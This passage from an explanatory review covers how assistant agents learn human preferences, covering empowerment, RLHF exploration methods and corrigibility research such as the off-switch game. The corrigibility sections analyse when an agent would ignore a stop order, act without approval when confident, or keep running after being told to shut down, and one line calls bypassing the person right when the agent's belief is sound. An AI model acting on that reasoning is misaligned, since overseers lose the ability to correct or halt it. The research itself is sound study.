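Here e is about 2.72 and β is the reliability of a noisily rational person. The result holds if the agent looks far enough ahead, the person can reach every state, and their goals are spread evenly over all possibilities. The last condition is strong, because real people want a few outcomes very much and don't care about most of the rest. An agent could raise the average by opening options that this particular person would never use.

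In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, the agent passed ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowerment agent scored highest in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference agent was a weak baseline, doing no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The paper doesn't test the empowerment agent with real people.

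### Finishing only the obvious code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to software that suggests code as a programmer types. If a language model can easily predict the next piece of code, the programmer gains little influence over the program by writing it themselves. The agent should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

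To train it, the researchers take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and multiply the probabilities of the words that follow. The agent learns to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/4 and the next four words have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The running product is 0.90, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19, so the agent learns to write three words and stop.

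This only approximates empowerment. Predictable text can't have much influence, but text may also have little influence even when it's unpredictable. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

Eighteen people tried this agent and an untrained version of the same model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the empowerment agent 78% of the time, and accepted 8.1% of its suggestions compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's. The empowerment agent made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained model, and its suggestions were about half as long. These figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the empowerment agent and 21 from the untrained model. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people preferred the agent that wrote less than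 half as much of their code.

People may have preferred the agent simply because it interrupted them less, which an agent could do without any theory of empowerment. Their preference also doesn't show that the agent left them with more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with AI assistants that had more potential to disempower the user got higher approval ratings.

The method also relies on predicting the person, though without an explicit goal. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a similar idea in Minecraft, with an agent that acted only when it was confident of the person's next move. It saved the simulated person about five actions out of 245, while the agent that inferred which house the person was building saved about 65. Completing predictable steps seems to help more in programming, where much of the text is routine, than in a task where the useful work depends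 on what the person is trying to build.

### When more options are not more help

In Lunar Lander, a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft is easy to control and can still go almost anywhere, but the player wanted to land. Many goals, like landing, require giving up alternatives. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of holiday. An agent that tried to protect those choices would be working against the family.

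One person's options can also come at someone else's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a bystander in small grid worlds where an agent was helping a user. They counted how often the bystander had less influence over events than with an agent that acted at random:

| What the agent can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
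|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the agent stayed on the square the bystander wanted to reach, and sometimes it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no reason to go there. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring agent froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured the user's goal.

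Another agent maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the user-only agent had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the method doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

### A robot that can still be told

An assistant's attempt to infer a person's goal can itself leave that person with no way to get what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes, X or Y, from blocks. At one point the person can add a block at the side or on top. Only the side is useful for X, while either place works for Y.

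Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants X always chooses the side, and someone who wants Y chooses it half the time. If the robot's belief in X was b, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

Starting from 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33, so the robot still builds Y. A block on top would point to Y even more strongly. When b is below one third, even a person who never makes a mistake can't get X.

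A robot that expects people to teach it interprets the same move differently. It infers that someone who wanted Y would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean X. The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this strategy maximally empowering, although the robot reaches it by inferring a goal. They prove that a short calculation solves the whole game exactly when a single move can settle what the person wants, and they tested it on this block-building task. Larger tasks will often need more than one move. As in the cooking game, the robot can still misread someone who isn't trying to teach it.

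## How do language-model assistants learn what users want?

Language-model assistants learn about preferences at two stages. During training, developers collect comparisons from many evaluators and adjust the model towards the responses that people in general prefer, so θ describes a population. During use, the assistant tries to work out what one user wants, over a single conversation or many sessions, so θ describes that individual.

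Training alone can't do both jobs. Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer meal A of the two meals, and each evaluator names their preferred meal 80% of the time. A then wins 62% of comparisons, the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, and a model trained to maximise that score recommends A to everyone. More labels (evaluators' choices) would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the 30% who prefer B. The assistant can help them only by learning something about them while they use it.

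### Responses that nobody gets to judge

In the standard version of RLHF, the model generates both responses in each comparison, and they differ only because it samples them randomly. Researchers call this *passive exploration*. If the model almost never produces the best kind of response, evaluators will rarely see it.

Training also holds the model close to the original. Let λ be the strength of that pull. The policy that best balances reward against it gives each response a probability proportional to

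original probability × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose the original model gives a certain response one time in 1,000, and this response is worth 1 more than any other. With λ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and gives it 96% of the time. But nobody can discover that the response is better until it appears in a comparison, which takes 1,000 draws on average.

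Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that passive exploration can take a very long time to get close to the best policy. In their example, which has only two possible responses, it stays well short of the best policy for at least ½ exp(1/(8λ)) rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink as λ falls. That is about 260 rounds when λ is 0.02 and about 134,000 when it is 0.01. So passive exploration is worst when λ is small, which is when developers want the model to move a long way from where it started.

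### Adding an exploration bonus

Their remedy modifies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular shortcut that does without a separate reward model. DPO reads a reward from how far training has changed each response's probability:

implied reward = λ × ln(new probability / original probability) + a constant for the prompt

Training adjusts the model until the differences in implied reward account for the evaluators' choices. If evaluators choose response 1 over response 2 80% of the time and λ is 0.1, training has to raise the odds of response 1 against response 2 by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. Small changes in token probabilities can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of them. In *online* DPO, the updated model then produces new responses for evaluators to compare.

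Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) adds one term to the quantity that training minimises:

DPO loss + α × Σ ln(new probability of a response the original model gave)

The sum runs over the original model's responses in earlier comparisons, and α sets the size of the bonus. Making familiar responses less likely reduces this term and leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. The DPO loss counteracts this where evaluators have shown that a familiar response is good. Nothing counteracts it where there is no evidence, so the model treats untested responses as better than the evidence supports. If one of them is good, the model has found something useful, and if not, evaluators reject it and the next update corrects the mistake.

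Optimism can work here because the model gets feedback on a response by producing it. The same optimism failed in Jeon and Van Roy's bandit, where asking a question always looked worse than acting. Each XPO comparison pairs a response from the current model with one from the original. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current model can make the algorithm stop exploring properly.

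The number of comparisons XPO needs provably doesn't grow exponentially as λ shrinks. It still grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because people who almost never choose the worse response reveal little about how much worse it is. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different way of sampling responses, with a regret bound that is polynomial in all the model's parameters.

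The experimental evidence for XPO is much weaker than the theory. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. The bonus raised its score from 27.3 to 29.4 on one chat benchmark and from 24.9 to 27.2 on another. They caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these scores by three or four points, which is more than either gain.

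### Does the bonus do what its name says?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind several similar bonuses. The usual derivation adds a term that trains the reward model to make the best achievable score high, but that score already includes the penalty for moving away from the original model. They found that with the usual penalty, the bonus reduces to a constant, so training with it leads to the same policies as training without it. With some other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the original model already gives often.

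The proof applies to the derivation and not to every algorithm built on it. Li, Oh and Li show that the approximations developers make in practice, including XPO's extra term, do favour rarely seen responses. They then designed a more general family of bonuses with this property. The table shows how often a reward model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's:

| Training method | Mistral model | Llama model |
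|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| Two other earlier bonuses | 77.6%, 78.6% | 74.2%, 71.6% |
| New bonuses (three versions) | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The earlier bonuses sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The new ones did better in every case, but only by one to three points, again about the size of the seed effects Xie and colleagues warned of. On a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, one of the three versions scored slightly below plain DPO.

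Li, Oh and Li found a clearer result on a harder test, training models on 12,000 maths problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. The model trained with a bonus then solved 62–63% of problems across three benchmarks within 16 attempts, compared with 57% for DPO. This fits the theory, since a bonus should matter most when the model rarely produces good responses. But the result may not extend to requests for advice, where a program can't check the answer as it can in maths, and a response may be rare because few people would want it.

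If the bonus is too small, training proceeds as it would without one, and if it is too large, it interferes with learning from the comparisons.

### Comparing the responses the agent is unsure about

Developers can let the model write many responses and choose which two to show an evaluator, instead of changing what the model tends to write. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had a small language model write 100 candidate responses to each prompt and scored them with an *ensemble* of ten small reward models. All ten learned from the same comparisons but started from different random settings, so their scores differed most where there was little evidence.

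The researchers compared several ways of choosing a pair. *Infomax* picks the pair for which the ensemble's predictions differ most. *Double Thompson sampling* uses the dueling-bandit rule described earlier, pairing the responses that two randomly drawn reward models score highest. Infomax learned quickly at first but then fell well behind, probably because it kept choosing responses that were already clearly poor. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about 3,000 comparisons to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

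A larger model simulated the evaluators and, when given the same pair twice, gave the same answer only about 62% of the time. The researchers interpreted this as representing disagreement between people more than inconsistency within one person. They point out that training on such answers optimises for a pool of raters rather than any individual.

In that study, the reward model picked the best of the language model's 100 responses, and the language model never changed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated both models after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 responses, and a 100-member ensemble selected the pair its members disagreed about most. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the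 most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched *offline* RLHF trained on 200,000. The offline version collected all its comparisons from the original model before changing it.

Exploration accounts for only part of that saving. Updating the model continually also helped a great deal. Earlier attempts at continual updating tended to collapse after a while. Here, the training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it is preferred to the other response, minus one half. Adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the collapse.

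Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion. They fitted curves to their results and extended the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they had used. Unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured, this thousandfold saving depends on both curves keeping their shape.

Infomax probably succeeded here, after failing earlier, because the candidate responses now came from a model that was itself improving. As poor responses became rarer, the agent had fewer chances to waste comparisons on them.

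### When an informative comparison teaches badly

Some of these methods do worse than choosing at random when the comparisons train a language model directly. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses from 30 language models, used different rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had a large language model judge them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of comparisons with DPO, and trained a separate reward model on the same data. The table gives the improvement over the starting point, in percentage points:

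| How the pair is chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large model against small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling tends to find two strong responses. This helps identify the best one, which was the task in the 2024 study, but a model trained with DPO learns little from a choice between two good responses. Methods that look for a large gap in quality give the model clearer examples of what to do and what to avoid. The model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these methods than with 60,000 chosen at random. The ranking of the selection methods depends partly on how the model is trained, since random pairs worked much better with two alternatives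 to DPO, but only when there were many pairs.

The method in the last row uses no labels. It always pairs a large model's response with a small model's and assumes that the large model's is better. It produced the best language model of the six, mostly because of its score on one chat benchmark. Much of what these benchmarks measure therefore seems to be general quality, which people rarely disagree about, so a method that saves labels on them may not do so on questions where people's preferences differ.

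*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on choosing comparisons at all. It tested a method that picks the prompts where the model's responses are most unpredictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implied reward. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method did no better than random choice overall, and each cycle of choosing and updating took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was stability. On one 2-billion-parameter model, training on random pairs sometimes damaged general abilities badly, with an average loss of about 10 points on standard benchmarks, while training on chosen pairs caused almost no loss.

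These results may be compatible. Oh and colleagues compared responses from a single model, which probably differed less in quality than responses from 30 models. They also tried only one selection method, which lacked an ensemble to distinguish real uncertainty from variety in wording. The two studies suggest that developers gain more from varied candidates than from a clever way of choosing among similar ones.

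### Which prompts need a label?

An agent can also save labels by asking about only some prompts. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), each reward model in an ensemble picks the response it scores highest out of 20, and the entropy of these picks measures the models' disagreement. The entropy is 0.69 if the ensemble splits evenly between two responses, and 0.33 if nine in ten models agree. An evaluator labels the prompts with the most disagreement in each batch, and the ensemble labels the rest. The ensemble's labels train the language model but not the reward models, which would otherwise be learning from their own predictions.

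On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used 18,300 labels, compared with 27,300 for the best rival method and 38,400 for online DPO. AERO and the best rival both scored 44.4 on a chat benchmark, while online DPO scored 40.5. These figures come from a single run, but in three runs on a smaller model, AERO used 30% fewer labels than the same rival and scored slightly higher. Sending the same share of prompts to the evaluator at random worked less well, so the choice of prompts mattered.

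The method can miss errors that the reward models share. If the models have all learned the same mistake, they agree on the prompts it affects, so those prompts look safe and are less likely to reach an evaluator who could correct it.

AERO also discards pairs where the ensemble predicts a nearly even split, roughly between 29% and 71%, on the grounds that they are inherently ambiguous. It would discard the two meals, with their 62% split. This is reasonable when training on a population, since the comparison has no clear winner. But such a split can also mean that two groups of people have firm and opposite preferences. An assistant that later serves one of those people should treat the split as a reason to ask which option that person prefers.

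Almost all these savings were measured with simulated labels. In AERO, the labels came from a reward model and were always correct and consistent. The only test here with human labels is less encouraging, although it used simulated control tasks instead of language. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), when the labels came from a crowd of annotators, choosing comparisons worked no better than picking them at random for any of the methods. The paper's own method was designed for a single annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends choosing the annotators as well as the comparisons, because some people are more reliable than others.

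Singhal and colleagues also note that they studied paid annotators, whereas some commercial assistants ask their own users to compare two responses. An odd experimental response takes a minute of a paid annotator's time, but in a live service it goes to someone who wanted help.

### Letting the model ask the questions

Once a model is in use, it can simply ask the user. The early system that set the pattern is *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE, from Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Someone who says they like reading about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve. Instead of leaving the user to foresee such ambiguities, GATE prompts a language model to ask about them. The aim is to minimise

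a × the user's effort + b × disagreement between the model's choices and the user's

where a and b set how much each matters. The researchers tried three kinds of question. The model could invent an example, such as an article about fusion cooking, and ask whether the user would read it. It could ask a yes-or-no question about a broader taste, such as an interest in health. Or it could ask an open question about the user's hobbies, which can bring out more but takes more work to answer.

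In one study, 388 people took part in tests on recommending articles, checking which email addresses are valid, and judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Each person spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, labelling examples, or writing a description of what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. Its questions often produced more useful information than people's own descriptions or labels did, and people reported that answering them took less effort. The questions also raised considerations that people hadn't thought of.

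These results are from 2023, and current models are far more capable. The experiment also compared only ways of asking questions, not when to ask them. Everyone had five minutes set aside for questions before the model did anything, so it didn't test whether an assistant should interrupt someone who wants to get on with a task. Some of the 2026 agents described earlier do decide whether to interrupt, and they may put off a question or act first and wait for a correction.

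### Measuring whether the assistant knows the user

Li, Tamkin and colleagues scored the model by the probability it gave to the user's actual answer. If it gave "yes" an 80% chance, it scored 0.8 when the user answered "yes" and 0.2 when they answered "no". They tracked how much this score improved minute by minute, so methods that learned faster scored better. Measuring improvement is important because a model can predict many answers without any information about the user. If 70% of people would read an article, guessing "yes" is right 70% of the time.

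However, the scoring rule favours overconfidence, which gives an assistant less reason to ask questions. A model that is rightly 70% sure of "yes" scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average if it reports 70%, but 0.70 if it reports 100%. Scoring the logarithm of the probability fixes this, because a model then does best on average by reporting what it believes.

### Learning to update like a Bayesian

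An assistant that asks good questions must also use the answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) studies this with a flight-recommendation task designed by Qiu and colleagues. In each round, the assistant chooses among three flights for a user whose preferences it can't see. A Bayesian assistant, which updates its belief about those preferences from round to round, provides the ideal recommendations.

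Developers can train a language model on this task using either the flight the user really prefers or the flight the Bayesian assistant would recommend on the evidence so far. Early in a conversation, nobody could work out the user's true preference from the evidence. With the two meals, the Bayesian recommendation after a single "B" is always B, but the person's true preference is still A 37% of the time. Training on true preferences therefore pairs the same evidence with different answers. With enough examples the model would learn the right odds, but the Bayesian recommendations show it directly what to conclude from the evidence.

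The paper concludes, as its full title states, that this training makes models as Bayesian as their beliefs allow. A model can fail because its belief about the user is wrong or because it doesn't act on a sensible belief, and these faults need different remedies. The Bayesian teacher also has to know the possible preferences in advance. This is feasible when a user is choosing between flights that differ in a few listed features, but much harder when a user wants help with a wedding speech.

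### Why a model trained on single replies rarely asks

A model that can ask good questions may still have learned not to ask them. In the usual form of RLHF, evaluators compare two replies to the same prompt without seeing what would happen next. Suppose 70% of evaluators want meal A and 30% want meal B, and one reply recommends A while the other asks which meal the person would like. If evaluators make no mistakes, those who want A prefer the recommendation and those who want B prefer the question. The reward model then scores the recommendation higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so training teaches the model to guess instead of asking.

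Raising the stakes barely changes this. If the wrong meal contains something the person is allergic to and is worth −10, recommending A at once is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 on average, so asking is clearly better. But the question still wins only 30% of comparisons, because each evaluator's choice counts equally, however much is at stake for them. The reward model therefore learns to favor recommending A over asking when the person's preference is unknown, even though each comparison accurately reflects what the evaluator wanted.

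Multi-turn training credits a reply for what happens later in the conversation. In the original two-meal example, the user's answer to a question is worth 0.10 of a good dinner. The model can therefore learn to ask when asking burdens the user by less than that, and to guess otherwise.

To train this way, developers need some way to tell how the conversation would have continued. Evaluators could compare whole conversations, but these take longer to read, and it is harder to tell which reply made the difference. Asghari and colleagues suggest adding a second model that predicts the reward still to come, so that a question scores well when it usually leads to high reward later. Dwaracherla and colleagues had already pointed out that an assistant may choose a response for its effect on later turns, and that finding such responses requires exploring over whole conversations.

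Developers can also have a simulated user continue the conversation, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is, as in the writing study by Suh and colleagues. A simulated user that answers every question fully and never acts annoyed will teach the assistant to ask too many questions.

### Rewarding what the assistant finds out

A long conversation may contain dozens of turns, and its final result says little about which question helped. Developers can give quicker feedback by rewarding each question for reducing uncertainty about the user. During training with simulated users, the true preference is known, so the reward can be

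log₂(probability of the true preference after the answer / probability before it)

Suppose the belief in A is 0.70 and the user does prefer A. If they say "A", the belief rises to 0.90 and the question scores 0.37 bits. If they misspeak and say "B", the belief falls to 0.37 and the question scores −0.93 bits. The question's average score over all users and answers is 0.24 bits, which is exactly its information gain.

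The assistant therefore receives a reward for good questions before the task's outcome is known. But like any measure of information gain, the reward does not depend on whether an answer will affect a decision. Restricting the reward to preferences that affect the present task would help, but it would also discourage questions whose answers would be useful in later tasks. A designer could instead estimate how often each preference will matter later and weight the reward accordingly.

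### Learning from edits and remembering the lesson

Users also reveal preferences without being asked when they edit what the assistant writes. An edit is a correction in the sense used earlier. It takes no extra time to collect, since the person was going to fix the text anyway. It shows exactly what they wanted instead, but not why they wanted it.

Suppose an assistant opens three emails to a colleague with "Dear", and each time the user changes it to "Hi". The user may prefer an informal greeting for everyone, or only for colleagues. Both explanations predict the same edits, so if they were equally likely before, they are equally likely afterward. More emails to the same colleague won't help distinguish them.

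The assistant can learn from an email to a client. It writes "Dear" and the user leaves it alone. If making an edit is as much trouble as sending back a meal in the earlier example, a user who wanted "Hi" would let "Dear" stand one time in three, and a user who wanted "Dear" would do so eight times in nine. The probability that the user wants "Hi" for everyone therefore drops from 0.50 to 0.27. So the assistant learns most from an edit, or from the lack of one, when the situation is new.

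The assistant has to store such lessons to use them in later sessions, but a short note can leave out how uncertain they are. After one "B" in the two-meal example, the agent only leans towards meal B and has good reason to ask again. If it writes down "prefers B" and later reads the note as a fact, asking again will seem to have no value. One misspoken answer could then determine the person's meals for months. A better note would record what the person said, when, and in what situation, so that the assistant could judge how far to trust it.

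The date matters because tastes change. Suppose the user has said "A" twice, which brings the assistant's belief that they prefer A to 0.97, and that each month there is a 5% chance that their preference switches. With no new evidence, the belief falls to 0.63 after a year, and asking becomes useful again. Even an assistant with a perfect record of what the user has said would still need to check some of it occasionally.

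## Does the agent still defer once it thinks it knows?

An agent that is sure what someone wants gains nothing by asking them, and it may gain nothing by obeying them either. If the person says "stop" but the agent is certain they would like the result, it can conclude that the person is mistaken.

*Deference* means letting the person's decision stand over the agent's own estimate of what is best. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a small model of when an agent would choose to do this. The agent is considering one action, worth U to the person. The person knows U, which may be negative, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent has three options:

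- act at once, bypassing the person, for U;
- switch itself off, for 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can allow it, for U, or switch the agent off, for 0.

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is then worth

E[max(U, 0)]

while acting is worth E[U]. The larger of U and 0 is never less than either of them, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the agent thinks that U could be positive or negative.

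Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 2p − 1 on average. Waiting for a person who judges perfectly is worth p, because that person allows the action only when it is good. At p = 0.7, waiting is worth 0.70 and acting is worth 0.40. Even at p = 0.99, waiting is worth slightly more, at 0.99 compared with 0.98.

This answers a common argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent in the game values the coffee only if the person does, and the person reaching for the switch is evidence that they don't. If the agent treated the switch as a random event, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U], and the agent would do better to act or switch itself off.

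### A judge who is right four times in five

Now suppose the person judges correctly only 80% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p), or p − 0.2:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act | Wait | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |

The agent waits when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, its confidence exceeds the person's accuracy, and it stops deferring.

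This follows from Bayes' rule. If the agent's confidence is 0.7, an order to stop lowers it to 0.37, just as a single "B" did with the two meals, so the agent agrees that it should stop. If its confidence is 0.9, the same order lowers it only to 0.69. The agent still expects the action to do more good than harm, so it gains nothing by giving the person a veto.

If the agent's belief is sound, acting without the person's approval is the right policy. Of 100 actions that the agent rates at 0.9, 90 are good. The person would wrongly block 18 of the good ones and rightly block 8 of the bad ones, so bypassing the person gives a net gain of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

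But suppose the agent is overconfident, and only half the actions it rates at 0.9 are good. Acting is then worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 0.30. The agent still acts, because it calculates the value of acting from its own estimate of 0.9. It is therefore least likely to defer when it is confidently wrong, which is when the person most needs it to.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a bad action is worth −10 instead of −1, and the person is still right 80% of the time, the agent keeps deferring until it is about 97.6% confident. A noisily rational person who is right 80% of the time about ±1 would be right 94% of the time about ±2. The 94% figure seems optimistic for unfamiliar plans, where the stakes may be high and the consequences hard to see.

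Designers could try to get the agent to defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthened the incentive to wait but made the agent less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They assumed particular forms for the agent's belief and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed those assumptions and found that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

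### A person who can't see what the agent sees

Even someone who reasons perfectly may lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who asks an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their operating system is the old version or the new one. Only the agent knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

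| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Person has the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the person does best to allow the code on the new version and stop it on the old one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So under the best plan, the agent sometimes acts without asking, even though the person never makes a mistake.

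The agent could always defer if it could tell the person everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, or letting the person and the agent exchange limited messages, made the optimal agent defer less.

Repeating the game can also weaken deference. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (CIRL is the older name for assistance games) describes an agent with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The agent proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. It learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good, and shutting down would give up the 99 remaining rounds in which to find out. So it stays on, does nothing that round and proposes the other action in the next. Giving the person a separate "wait" response solves this, because "shut down" then means neither action is worth taking. The failure is also fairly mild, since the agent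 still doesn't take the action the person rejected.

The proof that waiting is best also assumes that the agent values information and will learn the truth from it. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

### Obedience falls as the agent learns

In the off-switch game, the agent's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that learns θ from the person's orders. At each step the person gives an order, and the agent either follows it or does something else. *Obedience* is the probability that the agent follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is the average extra reward the agent earns compared with always obeying.

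An agent with a correct model never has a negative autonomy advantage. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, its obedience falls as it learns, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one. If someone gives the best order 80% of the time, the agent ends up obeying 80% of the time. A person who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from such an agent, but the gain takes longer because their orders reveal less about θ.

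This depends on the agent having the right list of things that people care about. Suppose the agent chooses restaurants only by food and price, and the person orders it to book one with worse food and higher prices than another because the other has stairs. No θ the agent considers makes that order the best one, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and books the restaurant with stairs.

More orders won't correct this, because the agent's model of preferences can't represent what they have in common. Hadfield-Menell reports that an agent with an incomplete model of preferences can go on choosing badly indefinitely. The problem gets worse if the agent also estimates how reliable the person is. It treats each order to avoid stairs as another mistake, so it lowers that estimate and defers even less.

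In Milli and colleagues' simulations, an agent whose model left out features people cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An agent whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually gained the full benefit of not always obeying. Designers who are unsure whether people care about a feature are therefore safer including it.

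A wrong estimate of the person's reliability can also mislead the agent. With the two meals, an agent that thought the person was right only 60% of the time would still give A a probability of 0.61 after one "B", and would go on serving A when it should switch. Milli and colleagues found that a cruder agent avoids this problem. It ignores its starting belief and uses whichever θ makes the orders so far most probable. If the person is noisily rational, this agent's actions don't depend on how reliable it thinks the person is. It also follows the first order whenever some θ would make that order the best one.

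They used this last property to detect a bad model. The agent obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. An agent with a complete list of features should nearly always pass. If the agent often fails, its list is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved the results of agents with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

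### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Even with a complete list of possible preferences, behaviour may not identify the right one. In the meal formula, β and the difference in value appear only as a product. Someone who chooses A 80% of the time may value A more by 1 and have β = ln 4. They may instead value B more by 1 and have β = −ln 4, so that they usually choose the option they value less. Both descriptions predict the same choices, however many dinners the agent observes.

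Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved the general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any reward can produce any behaviour, given the right planner. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because every reward still has a planner that would produce all the behaviour observed.

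Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest, but the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Other bad explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants to do whatever they did. A realistic explanation has to specify each bias in detail, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from such cases that the realistic explanation is more complex, though they don't prove it.

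An agent therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which it can't derive from behaviour alone. One is that β is positive, which rules out the reversed explanation. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. But an agent can't learn from any amount of data that its assumptions are wrong, and an agent with the reversed explanation would take "stop" as encouragement.

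A sound human model can also leave the agent in doubt. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac generalised the block-building example, in which one move suited both shapes. Suppose k actions are best for goal X, and all of them are also among the m best for goal Y. If the person chooses at random among the best actions for their goal, one of these k actions raises the agent's belief in X from b to

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

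This stays below 1 however reliable the person is. When k and m are equal, the action reveals nothing about which goal they have.

### What hard decisions reveal

Some choices reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat someone for a heart attack. If the tests leave no doubt, every competent doctor does the same thing, so the decision shows nothing about how they weigh missing a heart attack against treating someone who isn't having one. If the tests are ambiguous, a doctor who fears missing a heart attack will treat patients whom another would send home.

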